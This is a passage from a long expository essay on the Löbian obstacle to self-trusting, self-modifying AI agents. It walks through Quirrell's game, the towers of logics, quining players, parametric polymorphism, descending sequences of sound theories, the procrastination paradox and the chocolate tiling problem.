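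No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, so one might object that A was bound to fail anyway. We can prove this limit within the game. Given any program H, we can build a player that, when Quirrell shows it a program p, runs H for as many steps as p has characters. If H has stopped by then, the player self-destructs, and if not, it takes the winnings. Quirrell can show it programs of any length, so the player is safe exactly if H never stops. An algorithm for deciding safety would thus decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

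But A only needs to find one good child that it can prove safe, and it can reject other programs without determining whether they are safe. AI(7), for example, takes the winnings whenever it fails to find a proof, whether the program is unsafe or merely hard to analyse. A can also design B so that a proof is easy to find, as programmers do with software they intend to verify. Undecidability does not prevent this, but the Löbian obstacle does, because it affects even a child that A knows well and that differs from A only in hardware.

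For many kinds of safety, Löb's theorem may be as harmless in practice as undecidability, which rarely troubles programmers when they prove useful facts about software. For example, a program stage that blocks certain commands works whether or not B's own reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem becomes relevant when B's safety depends on the truth of what B proves. That will be common if A wants B to find good actions that nobody thought of in advance, because B can't use a fixed list of forbidden commands to work out which new action is a good one.

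It is uncertain how often real systems would be in this position. MIRI thought it unlikely that real-world agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving AI systems to use some form of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence in a property of their future source code.

### Believing in soundness without proving it

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* challenges the demand for proof. An agent that acts on what it proves in L already relies on L being sound, although it cannot prove this. This belief is about L and does not have to be a theorem of L. If A relies on its own proofs in L, it should rely just as much on B's. Mathematicians likewise trust one another's proofs without first proving that mathematics is consistent.

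One reader of the essay replied that this creates a new logic with the same gap. Let L′ be L together with the belief that L is sound. An agent that reasons in L′ can trust a child that reasons in L, but not one that shares its belief and so reasons in L′. It therefore cannot trust a copy of itself. Changing the belief to "L is sound, and so is this belief" doesn't help, because a logic with that axiom proves its own soundness and is therefore inconsistent.

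In the discussion, the essay's defender argued that A does not need B to hold the belief. If A wants B only to produce proofs in L, B's other beliefs make no difference. This works for one generation, and Fallenstein's tower already includes that case. If L is PA(6), then L′ is PA(7), and an agent that believes PA(6) is sound can accept AI(6). But AI(6) does not share that belief, so it cannot accept another AI(6) for the reason its parent did. The essay's approach needs a rule for when an agent should act on a belief it cannot prove. When asked for one, the defender answered that the agent's reasoning would not change. But if the reasoning of an agent like AI(7) does not change, it will still take the winnings when Quirrell shows it a copy of itself.

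Agents that simply trust their future selves can also go wrong. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same source code. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

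The paradox needs little more than an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning. A version of it also affects Christiano's probabilistic system. An agent that uses ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

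### Limited proof search

Löb's theorem, as stated above, concerns proofs of any length, but a real agent can search only a limited number of proofs. AI(7) stops after 3^^^3 theorems. Perhaps PA(7) cannot prove that all its proofs of safety are correct, but can prove this for the proofs that AI(7) will examine.

PA(7) can prove by brute force that AI(7) is safe. The proof lists the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA(7), with their proofs, and picks out those of the form "q is safe". These theorems name every program that AI(7) would ever accept. Each comes with a proof in PA(7) that the program is safe, so PA(7) can prove that AI(7) accepts only safe programs and is therefore safe itself. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the argument goes through the proofs one at a time and never uses the general principle that whatever PA(7) proves is true.

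However, AI(7) will not find this proof. The proof contains all 3^^^3 proofs that AI(7) has time to examine, so if the theorems come in order of proof length, AI(7) stops long before reaching it. A parent with a larger search limit could find it, but the search required grows very quickly with the number of theorems the child examines. For a child that examines only 1,000 theorems, the listing takes at least 1,000 symbols. In an alphabet of two symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of that length, or about 10³⁰¹, and the parent may have to search a large part of them. This is Yudkowsky's problem of the logarithmically smaller child again. The proof also names every program that the child would accept, which violates the Vingean principle.

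A cleverer proof might be much shorter than the list, and Löb's original theorem does not rule this out. Addressing this possibility requires repeating the derivation with a length limit on every □. The limits cannot all be equal, because a proof that a text is a proof is usually longer than the text. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. A parent therefore cannot assume that limiting its proof search makes Löb's theorem irrelevant. Critch also used the result to study games between agents that can write proofs about themselves and one another.

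## A child recognised as equivalent to its parent

When Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself, AI(7) takes the winnings because it looks for a proof that the copy is safe and cannot find one. A player could instead accept a new program if it finds a proof that the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they make the same choice on every input. The parent then proves only that the child behaves as the parent would, so the child is safe if the parent is.

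### Players that recognise themselves

Let Clone be a player that doubles down if Quirrell shows it exactly its own source code, and otherwise takes the winnings. Clone needs access to its own code, which quining provides. Stanford lecture slides assume that any program can include a function that returns its own source.

Clone's safety is easy to prove. If Clone were unsafe, there would be a sequence of programs that starts with Clone and ends with one that self-destructs, in which each program before the last doubles down on the next. But Clone doubles down only on Clone, so every program in the sequence would be Clone, and Clone has no instruction to self-destruct. The proof doesn't involve the soundness of any logic, so it can be done in PA. Even AI(0), which is at the bottom of Fallenstein's tower and had no players left to accept, can double down on Clone. After that, the score doubles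 for as long as Quirrell keeps offering Clone.

Clone rejects a copy of itself that differs by a single comment in the code. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post from 2017, calls this kind of rule too sensitive to implementation details. A more tolerant player, Twin, searches for a proof in PA that the new program is equivalent to Twin, and doubles down if it finds one. Twin accepts its own copy because PA can prove in a few lines that any program is equivalent to itself.

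Twin can also accept a faster version of itself. Tychonievich (2012) describes a program that, when idle, generates a random program and replaces itself with the new one if it performs the same task faster. He points out that equivalence is undecidable in general. But Twin, like AI(7), takes the winnings whenever it finds no proof.

If PA is sound, every program that Twin accepts is equivalent to Twin. Such a program therefore never self-destructs and accepts only programs equivalent to Twin, and the same holds for its children. PA(1) can use this argument to prove Twin safe, because it has axioms about the soundness of PA. PA cannot, at least if Twin's search has no limit, because it would have to prove that it never proves Boom equivalent to Twin. An inconsistent logic proves everything, so this would amount to a proof of PA's own consistency. Twin accepts its copy anyway, because it requires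 only a proof that the copy is equivalent to itself, not a proof that the copy is safe. Its programmers rely on PA being sound, but Twin does not have to prove that it is.

### Wei Dai's more permissive player

Fallenstein wanted a player that would still be useful if the proposed programs came from an AI's own unreliable mathematical intuition instead of from Quirrell, and objected that a quining player would accept only exact copies. In the discussion under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Wei Dai offered a player that accepts more. Call it D(n). It goes through the first n^^^n theorems of PA(n), and doubles down on a program p if one of them states:

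For every program q, p does not self-destruct when shown q, and if p doubles down on q, then D(m) doubles down on q for some m.

The child may be more cautious than the parent, since taking the winnings never violates this condition. The child may also accept programs that D(n) would reject, if some other member of the D family would accept them. D(3) therefore accepts D(4), which searches more theorems and uses a stronger logic. The proof is trivial because m in the condition can be 4 for every q.

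| Player | Accepts an exact copy of itself? | Accepts a provably equivalent, faster version? | Accepts a program that always takes the winnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI(7) | No | No | Yes |
| Clone | Yes | No | No |
| Twin | Yes | Yes | No |
| D(7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

D(n) is safe if every logic in the tower is sound. Call a program *covered* if it never self-destructs and doubles down only on programs that some D(m) would accept. It follows from the source code that every member of the family is covered. Any program that a D(m) accepts is also covered, because the theorem that led D(m) to accept it is true. So a covered program doubles down only on covered programs, and no sequence that starts with D(n) can reach a self-destruction.

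One commenter doubted that moving from PA(3) to PA(4) gained anything, since the player could start with PA(ω), which contains the axioms of every PA(n). Dai agreed that the numbering might give only "an illusion of self-improvement", because no member of the family can go beyond PA(ω). D(3) can accept a child with a stronger logic, but only one from a series that its own code already describes.

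The discussion then turned to logics that the code does not mention. Let D now be a single player that uses PA(ω), and let D_T be the same design with a weaker logic T. The first argument was that D would accept D_T. Each player accepts q if its logic proves a certain formula about q, so D would supposedly only have to show that PA(ω) proves everything T proves. The mistake was acknowledged after a reply pointed out that the two formulas differ, because each refers to its own player's code. D_T looks for a proof that q stays within the choices of D_T, while D looks for a proof that q stays within the choices of D.

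The conclusion may still be right. Another commenter had noticed that Löb's theorem makes Dai's player accept simple quining players, and a similar argument works for D_T if the players' searches have no limit and PA(ω) can prove that it contains T. Let S be the sentence "D_T stays within the choices of D".

1. Suppose that PA(ω) proves S, and that D_T accepts some program q.
2. Then T proves that q stays within the choices of D_T, and so does PA(ω).
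3. Combining this with S, PA(ω) proves that q stays within the choices of D. So D accepts q.
4. D_T never self-destructs, so steps 1 to 3 establish "if PA(ω) proves S, then S". PA(ω) can carry out this reasoning itself.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA(ω) proves S, and D accepts D_T.

Löb's theorem helps the parent here, but with a small change to the rule it makes the parent accept bad programs. A commenter in 2012 proposed a player X that accepts p if PA proves "if X is safe, then p is safe", and withdrew it after failing to prove that X was safe. The 2017 post examines the same rule in a simpler game, where a program must always say yes to chocolate and accept only successors that do the same. X accepts every bad program in that game. The same happens in Quirrell's game if the search is unlimited. A safe player accepts only safe programs, so "X accepts p" implies "if X is safe, then p is safe".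 If PA proves that X accepts p, it therefore proves the sentence X is searching for, and X accepts p. PA can prove this last implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that X accepts p. The argument works for any p, including Boom.

Dai's rule avoids this by requiring a proof that the child never self-destructs, without the condition "if X is safe". By 2017, according to the post, he had proposed a version without the numbering, in which the parent accepts a child if PA proves that the child always says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that the parent would accept.

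### Children whose moves the parent cannot compute

Yudkowsky objected to Dai's use of UDT 1.1, arguing that a parent that precomputes its child's exact actions cannot have a smarter child. A commenter replied with a variant of Quirrell's game in which precomputation is impossible but quining players still succeed.

In this variant, each program receives the round number n and an encrypted version of the next program. The key is f(n), where f is a function that takes longer to compute as n grows. To encrypt the next program, Quirrell writes its code and the key in binary, repeats the key along the length of the code, and flips every digit of the code that lines up with a 1 in the key. With the key 0110, for example, 10110010 becomes 11010100. Flipping the same digits again restores the original, so a program that has computed f(n) can read the program Quirrell is offering.

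Let T_f(n) be the time that the fastest algorithm needs to compute f(n). The program in control in round n has a time limit of

T(n) = C₀ + C₁ × T_f(n),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants, and Quirrell never submits a program that would exceed its limit. The human player writes the first program, which has to finish within T(0).

Suppose that computing f(n) takes 2ⁿ steps, C₀ is 1,000,000 and C₁ is 10:

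| Round | Steps needed to compute the key | Time limit in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,010 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,010,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11,485,760 |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 1.1 × 10¹³ |

The first program could compute the key for round 19, which takes 524,288 steps, but not the key for round 20. Even if it were given the encrypted text its descendant will receive in round 40, it could not work out whether the descendant should double down. Its programmer could store some later keys in its code, but only finitely many, and the game has infinitely many rounds.

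Clone needs only one extra step to play this game. In each round it computes the key, decrypts the next program, compares it with its own source code, and doubles down if the two match. The first program does not need any of the later keys, because its child will run the same code and the earlier proof of safety covers every round.

Another commenter described a version of Twin for the same game. It takes the time limit as an input, spends nearly all of its time searching for a proof that the next program is equivalent to itself, and doubles down if it finds one. In round 40, the program has about 9.9 × 10¹² steps left after computing the key, roughly nine tenths of the limit. If a proof takes a trillion steps to find, the first program would run out of time long before finding it, but its descendant in round 40 could succeed and accept a child that the first program would have had to reject.

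The example shows that a parent can accept a child without precomputing its moves, even moves the parent could not work out if it tried, though this does not refute Yudkowsky's inference. The child in round 40 has about eleven million times as much computing power as the first program. Accepting the child this way also satisfies the Vingean principle, because the parent reasons only that the child will do what the parent's own code prescribes for every input.

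This covers much of Yudkowsky's original case, in which B has more memory and faster processors than A. If A's program takes the available computing time as an input, A can recognise B as the same program with a larger value for that input, without following B's ten thousand weather forecasts. But equivalence does not show that the program works well with the larger value. Suppose the program counts its forecasts with a counter that returns to zero after 4,096. A, which follows a hundred, would never have triggered this fault, but B would trigger it on its first day. Clone avoids such surprises because it has a safety proof that covers every round. Without a comparable proof for its own program, A would have to base its trust in B on how the program behaved at a much smaller scale.

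### Children with a better design

Fallenstein doubted that quining would still work when a parent wants a child that is better at maximising expected utility with limited resources, because it seemed "rather limiting" to require that the child do nothing the parent wouldn't do. Fallenstein was not confident of this, and suggested that if the original AI has an adjustable number n, and comes closer to perfect expected utility maximisation as n grows, Dai's approach might produce a series of better and better agents.

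The reservoir illustrates both intuitions. If A averages the results of n simulated forecasts, a child with n = 10,000 belongs to the same family as a parent with n = 100, and may open gates that its parent would have kept shut. But suppose an engineer invents a way to predict floods without simulated forecasts. On some nights, a child using this method will open a gate that A's program would keep shut for every value of n. So A would reject this child, and the better the new method is, the more often it may differ from the old one.

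Dai's test also benefits from the fact that taking the winnings is always safe in Quirrell's game, so a child that doubles down less often than its parent can do no harm. At the reservoir, a child that opens gates less often may let the dam overflow, so a one-sided comparison of choices is not enough. A would need either full equivalence or some way to judge which differences are improvements.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to keep only part of the child fixed. All players would run inside an interpreter for a language called "Truly Safe", which has no self-destruct instruction and allows only successors that run inside the same interpreter. The code inside could be written in Pascal, Haskell or a dozen other languages, and if the game offered real choices, later generations could become better at making them. Fallenstein answered that such a player would probably reject the first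 program Quirrell offered. The suggestion also works only if the danger is a single instruction that a language can leave out, whereas at the reservoir the same command can flood the valley or save the dam, depending on the night.

### Copies built in the outside world

Dai also thought quining was unlikely to solve the real problem, so he asked what feature of that problem the toy game had left out. Yudkowsky answered that self-replacement is continuous with other actions. In every quining approach that he and Herreshoff had considered, the agent used one rule for modifying itself and another for acting on its environment. He wrote that such an agent could not build a copy of itself out of transistors, because the copy would not get the "privileged-special-case treatment".

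Suppose that A may rewrite its own code if the new code is equivalent to the old, but must prove that any other action leads to a good outcome before taking it. A can then install an optimised version of its program on its own processor. But if A loads the same program onto a second computer beside the gates, it is acting on the environment, so it must prove that the second computer will do good and faces the Löbian obstacle again. A could not trust the second computer, even though it would run the same code, because A does not count it as part of itself.

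Yudkowsky called this an arbitrary "Cartesian boundary", after Descartes's division between mind and matter, with different levels of mathematical trust for physical processes on either side. The boundary also means that the agent cannot judge all its actions by their predicted consequences. He added that quining was still worth exploring and might lead closer to a solution.

One of Dai's two answers was UDT 1.1, which needs no special rule for a copy made of transistors but has to compare whole policies.

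His other answer was that an agent able to act under *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about mathematical facts, might need no special rule either. Computer scientists have not proved that P ≠ NP, which would imply that no fast algorithm exists for a large class of problems. An agent therefore cannot prove whether searching for such an algorithm is a waste of time, but it still has to decide whether to search. Dai asked why an agent that can make that decision sensibly could not also build a child whose logic it cannot prove sound. It could choose among children with different logics by weighing the power of each logic against the risk that it is unsound, as a person would. This requires a way to assign reasonable probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and nobody in the discussion had one.

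## Chains of children with descending or adjustable logics

Fallenstein designed Quirrell's game to test another way for a player to accept a copy of itself. The chain of children runs from AI(7) and AI(6) down to AI(0), and the players' program texts differ only in one number, the level of their logic. Fallenstein proposed leaving this number open so that one text could serve as a player at any level.

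### A logic with an open level

In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein extends the language of PA with a symbol K, which stands for a whole number that no axiom specifies. The logic PA_K consists of PA plus, for every statement C that does not mention K, the axiom "if PA(K) proves C, then C".

Safety also has to come in degrees. A program is *safe for n steps* if Quirrell cannot cause a self-destruction within n decisions, counting the program's own as the first. Boom, which always self-destructs, is safe for 0 steps only. Gullible, which always doubles down, is safe for 1 step but not for 2, because it might accept Boom. A program is safe if it is safe for n steps for every n.

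The player AI_K doubles down on p if "p is safe for K steps" is among the first 3^^^3 theorems of PA_K. If it is, replacing K with 5 throughout the theorem's proof gives a proof in PA(6) that p is safe for 5 steps, and the same method works for any other number. So if the logics in the tower are sound, AI_K doubles down only on safe programs.

Fallenstein hoped that AI_K would accept a copy of itself by the following argument in PA_K:

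1. If AI_K doubles down on p, then PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps". This follows from the source code.
2. If PA_K proves "p is safe for K steps" and K > 0, then p is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. AI_K never self-destructs, and by steps 1 and 2 it accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps if K > 0. So AI_K is safe for K steps.

If K is 0, there is nothing to prove, since every program is safe for 0 steps. In step 2 the parent relies on the child's proofs, and this loses one step of safety. The logic here stays the same and only the claim about p gets weaker, whereas AI(7) loses a level of its logic with every child.

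The first proof of step 2 was wrong. Fallenstein had shown that for every number n, a proof in PA_K becomes a proof in PA(n + 1) when n replaces K. The next line substituted K − 1 for n. But the replacement operates on written symbols and needs a definite numeral, such as 4, while the value of K − 1 is unspecified. A reader, vi21maobk9vp, asked how that line worked, and Fallenstein found the gap while answering.

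*How to cheat Löb's theorem: my second try* (2012) makes step 2 an axiom instead. An intermediate version failed because its axioms covered only single statements, such as "Boom is safe for K steps", whereas step 2 has to cover every program at once. The final version, PPT.3, consists of PA plus, for every formula F(K, x), the axiom

for every x, if K > 0 and □F(K, x), then F(K − 1, x),

where □ means provability in PPT.3 itself. If F(K, x) is "x is safe for K steps", this axiom is step 2 with PPT.3 in place of PA_K. A player that uses PPT.3 can therefore complete the argument and accept its copy.

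A logic with an axiom that endorses its own proofs could be unsound, so Fallenstein proved that PPT.3 is sound, meaning that its theorems are true whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, the new axioms are trivially true because the condition K > 0 fails. Now suppose they are true when K is 4. Then everything PPT.3 proves is true when K is 4, so if it proves F(K, x), then F(4, x) is true. The axiom claims exactly this when K is 5, so the new axioms are true when K is 5 as well. The same reasoning applies from 5 to 6 and so on for every later number.

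Herreshoff asked why Löb's theorem does not make the system inconsistent. The statement "0 = 1" doesn't contain K, so replacing K with K − 1 leaves it unchanged, and the axiom seems to imply that if PPT.3 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Fallenstein answered that the axiom implies this only if K > 0. PPT.3 cannot prove K > 0, because its theorems must also be true when K = 0, so Löb's theorem does not apply. Adding the axiom K = 12 would give a logic that proves PPT.3 consistent, which is harmless because □ would still refer to PPT.3 and not to the new logic.

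Fallenstein called the method *parametric polymorphism*, after a feature of programming languages that lets one piece of code work with many types of data. In such a language, a function that returns its input unchanged can be applied to itself, because the two uses of the function can have different types. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up the method in their 2013 paper on tiling agents.

The child may have far more computing power than its parent. The argument depends only on whether a proof exists, not on how many theorems the child searches, so the player also accepts a version of itself with 4^^^^4 in place of 3^^^3.

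All generations share the same logic, however, and it is weak. If PPT.3 proves a statement that does not mention K, we can replace K with 0 throughout the proof. The new axioms then become trivial, leaving a proof in PA. For ordinary statements about numbers, PPT.3 is therefore no stronger than PA. Tripwire, for example, self-destructs only if it sees a proof of 0 = 1 in PA(6). AI(7) accepts it, but a player that uses PPT.3 does not. The player would need a proof that still holds when K is 1. In that case, the axioms of PPT.3 yield nothing beyond PA(1), which cannot prove PA(6) consistent.

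Fallenstein suggested strengthening PA_K with the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so some large enough value of K satisfies all the ones it uses. The resulting logic proves everything that any PA(n) proves, but Fallenstein did not know whether a player using it could still accept itself. Dai asked by email for a problem that parametric polymorphism solves and quining does not, and Fallenstein had no example.

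### An endless series of logics

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes an infinite chain, which they called the "waterfall", in which every child has a different logic. The logics T₀, T₁, T₂, … all contain PA, and each proves the next one sound. So a parent that uses T₀ can build a child that uses T₁, which can build a child that uses T₂.

In the simplest definition, Tₙ has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" for every formula φ. Exactly one series of logics fits such a definition, even though it looks circular because it defines T₀ from T₁, T₁ from T₂, and so on without reaching a starting point. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents the proof, which is by Will Sawin and Fallenstein.

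That series is inconsistent. PA can prove from the definition that every Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, cite a theorem that rules this out for any series of consistent logics that a program can list. So if a series is consistent, PA must be unable to prove that it follows this pattern.

Łełyk and Walsh reproduce a construction by the logician Albert Visser of a sequence of theories in which, if ZF (a standard set of axioms for set theory) is consistent, each theory Tₙ proves the next, Tₙ₊₁, sound. Tₙ has its axioms about Tₙ₊₁ only if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, this condition is met for every n. For any particular n, a program can confirm this by checking finitely many numbers, so Tₙ can prove Tₙ₊₁ sound. But PA cannot prove that the condition is met for every n, because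 it would have to prove ZF consistent, which it cannot do.

The logics in both Visser's series and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's are consistent. But consistency doesn't guarantee soundness, and a parent that relies on such a series can come to believe something false.

### The procrastination paradox

The agent that wants a button pressed and keeps waiting, which Fallenstein and Soares describe, shows what the false belief can be. Suppose that agent 0 uses T₀, agent 1 uses T₁, and so on. Each agent either presses the button or waits, and it waits only if its logic proves that some later agent will press the button. In T₀, agent 0 can argue as follows:

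1. Agent 1 will either press the button or wait.
2. If agent 1 waits, then T₁ proves that an agent after agent 1 will press the button.
3. T₁ is sound, so in that case an agent after agent 1 will press it.
4. Either way, an agent after agent 0 will press the button.

So agent 0 waits. Agent 1 can give the same argument about agent 2, and no agent ever presses the button. Each step looks reasonable, but the error is in step 3. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound, but T₁ proves that somebody will press the button, which is false.

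Proving this does not make the logics inconsistent. For any particular agent, T₀ can also prove that the agent waits. No finite set of these proofs contradicts the statement that some agent presses the button, because there is always a later agent that the set does not cover.

Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If every logic in an infinite series contains PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. A model is a collection of objects for which all the axioms are true. A nonstandard model of PA contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra objects that count as numbers and are larger than all of these. In such a model, the number of the agent that presses the button can be one of the extra objects. No such agent exists in the real world, and the button stays unpressed.

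The Löbian obstacle keeps Fallenstein and Soares's agent out of the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from approving even obviously safe rewrites. A logic that allows some trust in children would let the agent approve some of these rewrites. If the logic were also sound, the agent would still avoid the paradox, because a sound logic never proves that somebody will press a button if nobody will.

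PPT.3 is such a logic. If all agents use it, steps 1 and 2 of the argument still hold, but the axiom gives step 3 only if K > 0. Agent 0 can prove "if K > 0, somebody will press the button later". That is not enough to justify waiting, so Agent 0 presses the button itself.

### A sound series that never ends

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013), found another way out with Christiano at a MIRI workshop. It keeps the endless series but reduces what each logic proves about the next from soundness to consistency. Write Con(T) for the statement that T is consistent, and let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, which is ZF with one more axiom. The new series is

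Tₙ = PA + the axiom "if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁)".

For any particular n, PA can confirm ψ(n) by decoding n and checking whether it is such a proof. So if ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁).

To show that the series itself is consistent, Fallenstein considered what would happen if ZFC were inconsistent. Suppose that the first number to encode a contradiction were 3. Then ψ(3) would be false, the axiom of T₃ would be empty, and the first four logics would be:

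| Logic | Equivalent to |
|---|---|
| T₃ | PA |
| T₂ | PA + Con(PA) |
| T₁ | PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)) |
| T₀ | PA + Con(PA + Con(PA + Con(PA))) |

All of these are consistent, and ZFC can prove it. The number 3 plays no special part here, so the proof continues as follows:

1. ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
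2. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, by writing out the contradiction.
3. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is consistent.
5. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ would prove this as well as Con(T₁), and would be inconsistent itself. So T₁ is consistent, and by the same argument so is every later logic.

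The only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds. This axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is sound. A variant avoids relying on ZFC by having ψ(n) refer to contradictions in T₀ instead. Its consistency follows from that of PA, PA + Con(PA), and the other logics obtained by repeatedly adding a consistency statement.

The series does not violate Gödel's theorem, because no logic in it proves its own consistency. Łełyk and Walsh explain that the theorem does forbid a closed circle, in which T₀ proves Con(T₁), T₁ proves Con(T₂) and T₂ proves Con(T₀), since T₀ could then combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. An endless series avoids this problem because it never returns to its starting point. Łełyk and Walsh credit the first such series of sound logics to Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, who answered a question posed by Gaifman.

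Each child's logic is a little weaker than its parent's. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and it also proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot. Logicians commonly measure a logic's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. Ordinals extend the whole numbers beyond the finite, and they cannot decrease forever. Fallenstein points out that, from some generation on, all children therefore have logics of the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that this strength is that of PA, but had not had time to check.

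Trust in the child's consistency is enough when the goal is that something never happens. Suppose T₁ proves "the dam never overflows", and the reservoir and the weather are computable. If the dam did overflow at some hour, T₁ could also prove that it overflowed, by calculating events up to that hour. T₁ would then be inconsistent, but T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ can conclude that the dam never overflows. This argument covers all the child's proofs at once, so a parent that uses T₀ can accept a child that uses T₁.

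The same argument fails for "somebody will press the button at some time". If this is false, calculating any finite number of steps won't refute it, so T₁ could prove it and still be consistent. Agent 0 therefore has no grounds for waiting and presses the button. But calculating the first 100 steps can refute "somebody will press the button by step 100", so agent 0 may wait if it can prove that its successors will meet this deadline. Since the logics are sound, one of them will then press the button in time.

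A child in this series may have much more computing power than its parent, for the same reason as with PPT.3, but its logic must be strictly weaker. A parent also cannot pass on full trust by using a cleverer series of sound logics. Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem by Pakhomov and Walsh about *2-consistency*, a property between consistency and soundness that guarantees the truth of theorems such as "for every fault, there is a time after which it never recurs". By this theorem, no program can list an endless series of 2-consistent logics in which each proves the next 2-consistent. A chain of agents would need such a program, because each parent has to write its child's code.

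### Accepting a theorem from another agent

Trust is just as difficult when the other agent has already finished its proof. In *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013), Fallenstein imagines an AI that reasons in PA and comes across a separate theorem prover, also using PA, that displays a useful lemma. The AI can establish that the prover works correctly, and therefore that PA proves the lemma. But by Löb's theorem it cannot in general conclude that the lemma is true, even though it would have accepted the same proof had it carried it out itself.

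Fallenstein illustrates the reason for this caution with a parable. A mathematician states a surprising theorem and, when asked for the proof, says she learned the theorem from her thesis advisor. The advisor uses the same system of reasoning and states only what she has proved, so the mathematician counts the advisor's statement as a proof. The advisor learned the theorem from her own advisor, who learned it from his, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem. The agents with the button have the same problem in the other direction, since each relies on a later agent.

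Fallenstein concluded that a good solution must allow only finitely many links between an agent and whoever actually did the proof, so some quantity must decrease from link to link. In the tower, that quantity is the strength of the logic. Fallenstein found this unsatisfactory.

Nik Weaver suggested a rule that lets the logic stay the same. An AI may take an action if it has proved in PA that the action is safe, or that PA proves it safe, or that PA proves that PA proves it safe, and so on. Suppose the AI can prove "if the lemma is true, opening gate 3 is safe", and it knows from the prover's display that PA proves the lemma. It can then prove that PA proves that opening gate 3 is safe, so it may open the gate under Weaver's rule.

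If the prover applies the same relaxed standard to the lemmas it displays, the AI knows only that a proof of the lemma lies some number of links back. It cannot use the lemma unless the display also gives that number. If the number is 1,584, someone who learns the lemma from this display can pass it on with the number 1,585. Anyone who traces the lemma back through the stated number of links will reach an actual proof.

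One reader objected that the parable needs an infinite past, and that a chain with a first advisor would cause no trouble. Fallenstein had already replied to this kind of objection in the post, noting that PA can describe infinite worlds, so if a logic let its users reason like the advisors, one could turn the story into a formal proof of a contradiction. Another reader pointed out that real theorem provers make mistakes, so an AI would need probabilities anyway. Fallenstein agreed and said the problem might then disappear, but saw no reason to be confident that it would.

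Weaver's rule lets an AI use results from a prover with vastly more computing power, because the rule requires only that a proof exists. It does not help when the prover uses a stronger logic. If the display shows a lemma that the prover derived in PA(1), the AI cannot infer that PA proves the lemma, or that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on for any number of repetitions.

The rule is harder to apply to a child B that A has not built yet, because B has displayed no theorem from which A could read the number. If B will take only one action, A can write a ceiling for the number into B's code, but A's proof about B then needs a number at least one higher than that ceiling. If B builds a child of its own, that child's ceiling must be lower than B's, so the chain ends after finitely many generations, as in Fallenstein's tower.

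## A child that must have a proof for each successor in turn

Under Weaver's rule, A had to fix in advance how many links its descendants' proofs could have, and the chain ended when that number ran out. A parent can avoid setting a number by checking only that its child will not accept a successor unless a proof about that successor exists. It can then leave each later proof to the generation that needs it.

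### The chocolate problem

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the forum author cousin_it, poses a simpler game than Quirrell's. James Payor returned to it in May 2025 in *Working through a small tiling result*. A program is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program, which it can accept or refuse as its successor. The program must accept the chocolate, and so must every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. A program that refuses all successors can meet this condition, but the aim is to write one that accepts a broad range of them.

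cousin_it also gives the programs a *provability oracle*, an imaginary device that reports instantly and correctly whether PA proves a given sentence. Write Choc(X) for "X accepts the chocolate", Acc(X, Y) for "X accepts Y as its successor" and □φ for "PA proves φ". Payor allows other logics in place of PA.

It is tempting to call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. But this does not settle every case. A program that accepts the chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself would be good if and only if it is good, so either answer fits. Payor's first definition therefore uses finite chains:

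good₁(X) ↔ for every finite chain X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ that starts with X, if Acc(Xᵢ, Xᵢ₊₁) for every i < n, then Choc(Xₙ).

The program that accepts only its copies is now good, because every chain consists of copies that accept the chocolate. Let Bot₁ be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y exactly if □good₁(Y). If PA is sound, Bot₁ is good. But it does not accept itself:

1. PA proves that X is good₁ exactly if X accepts the chocolate and every successor that X accepts is good₁.
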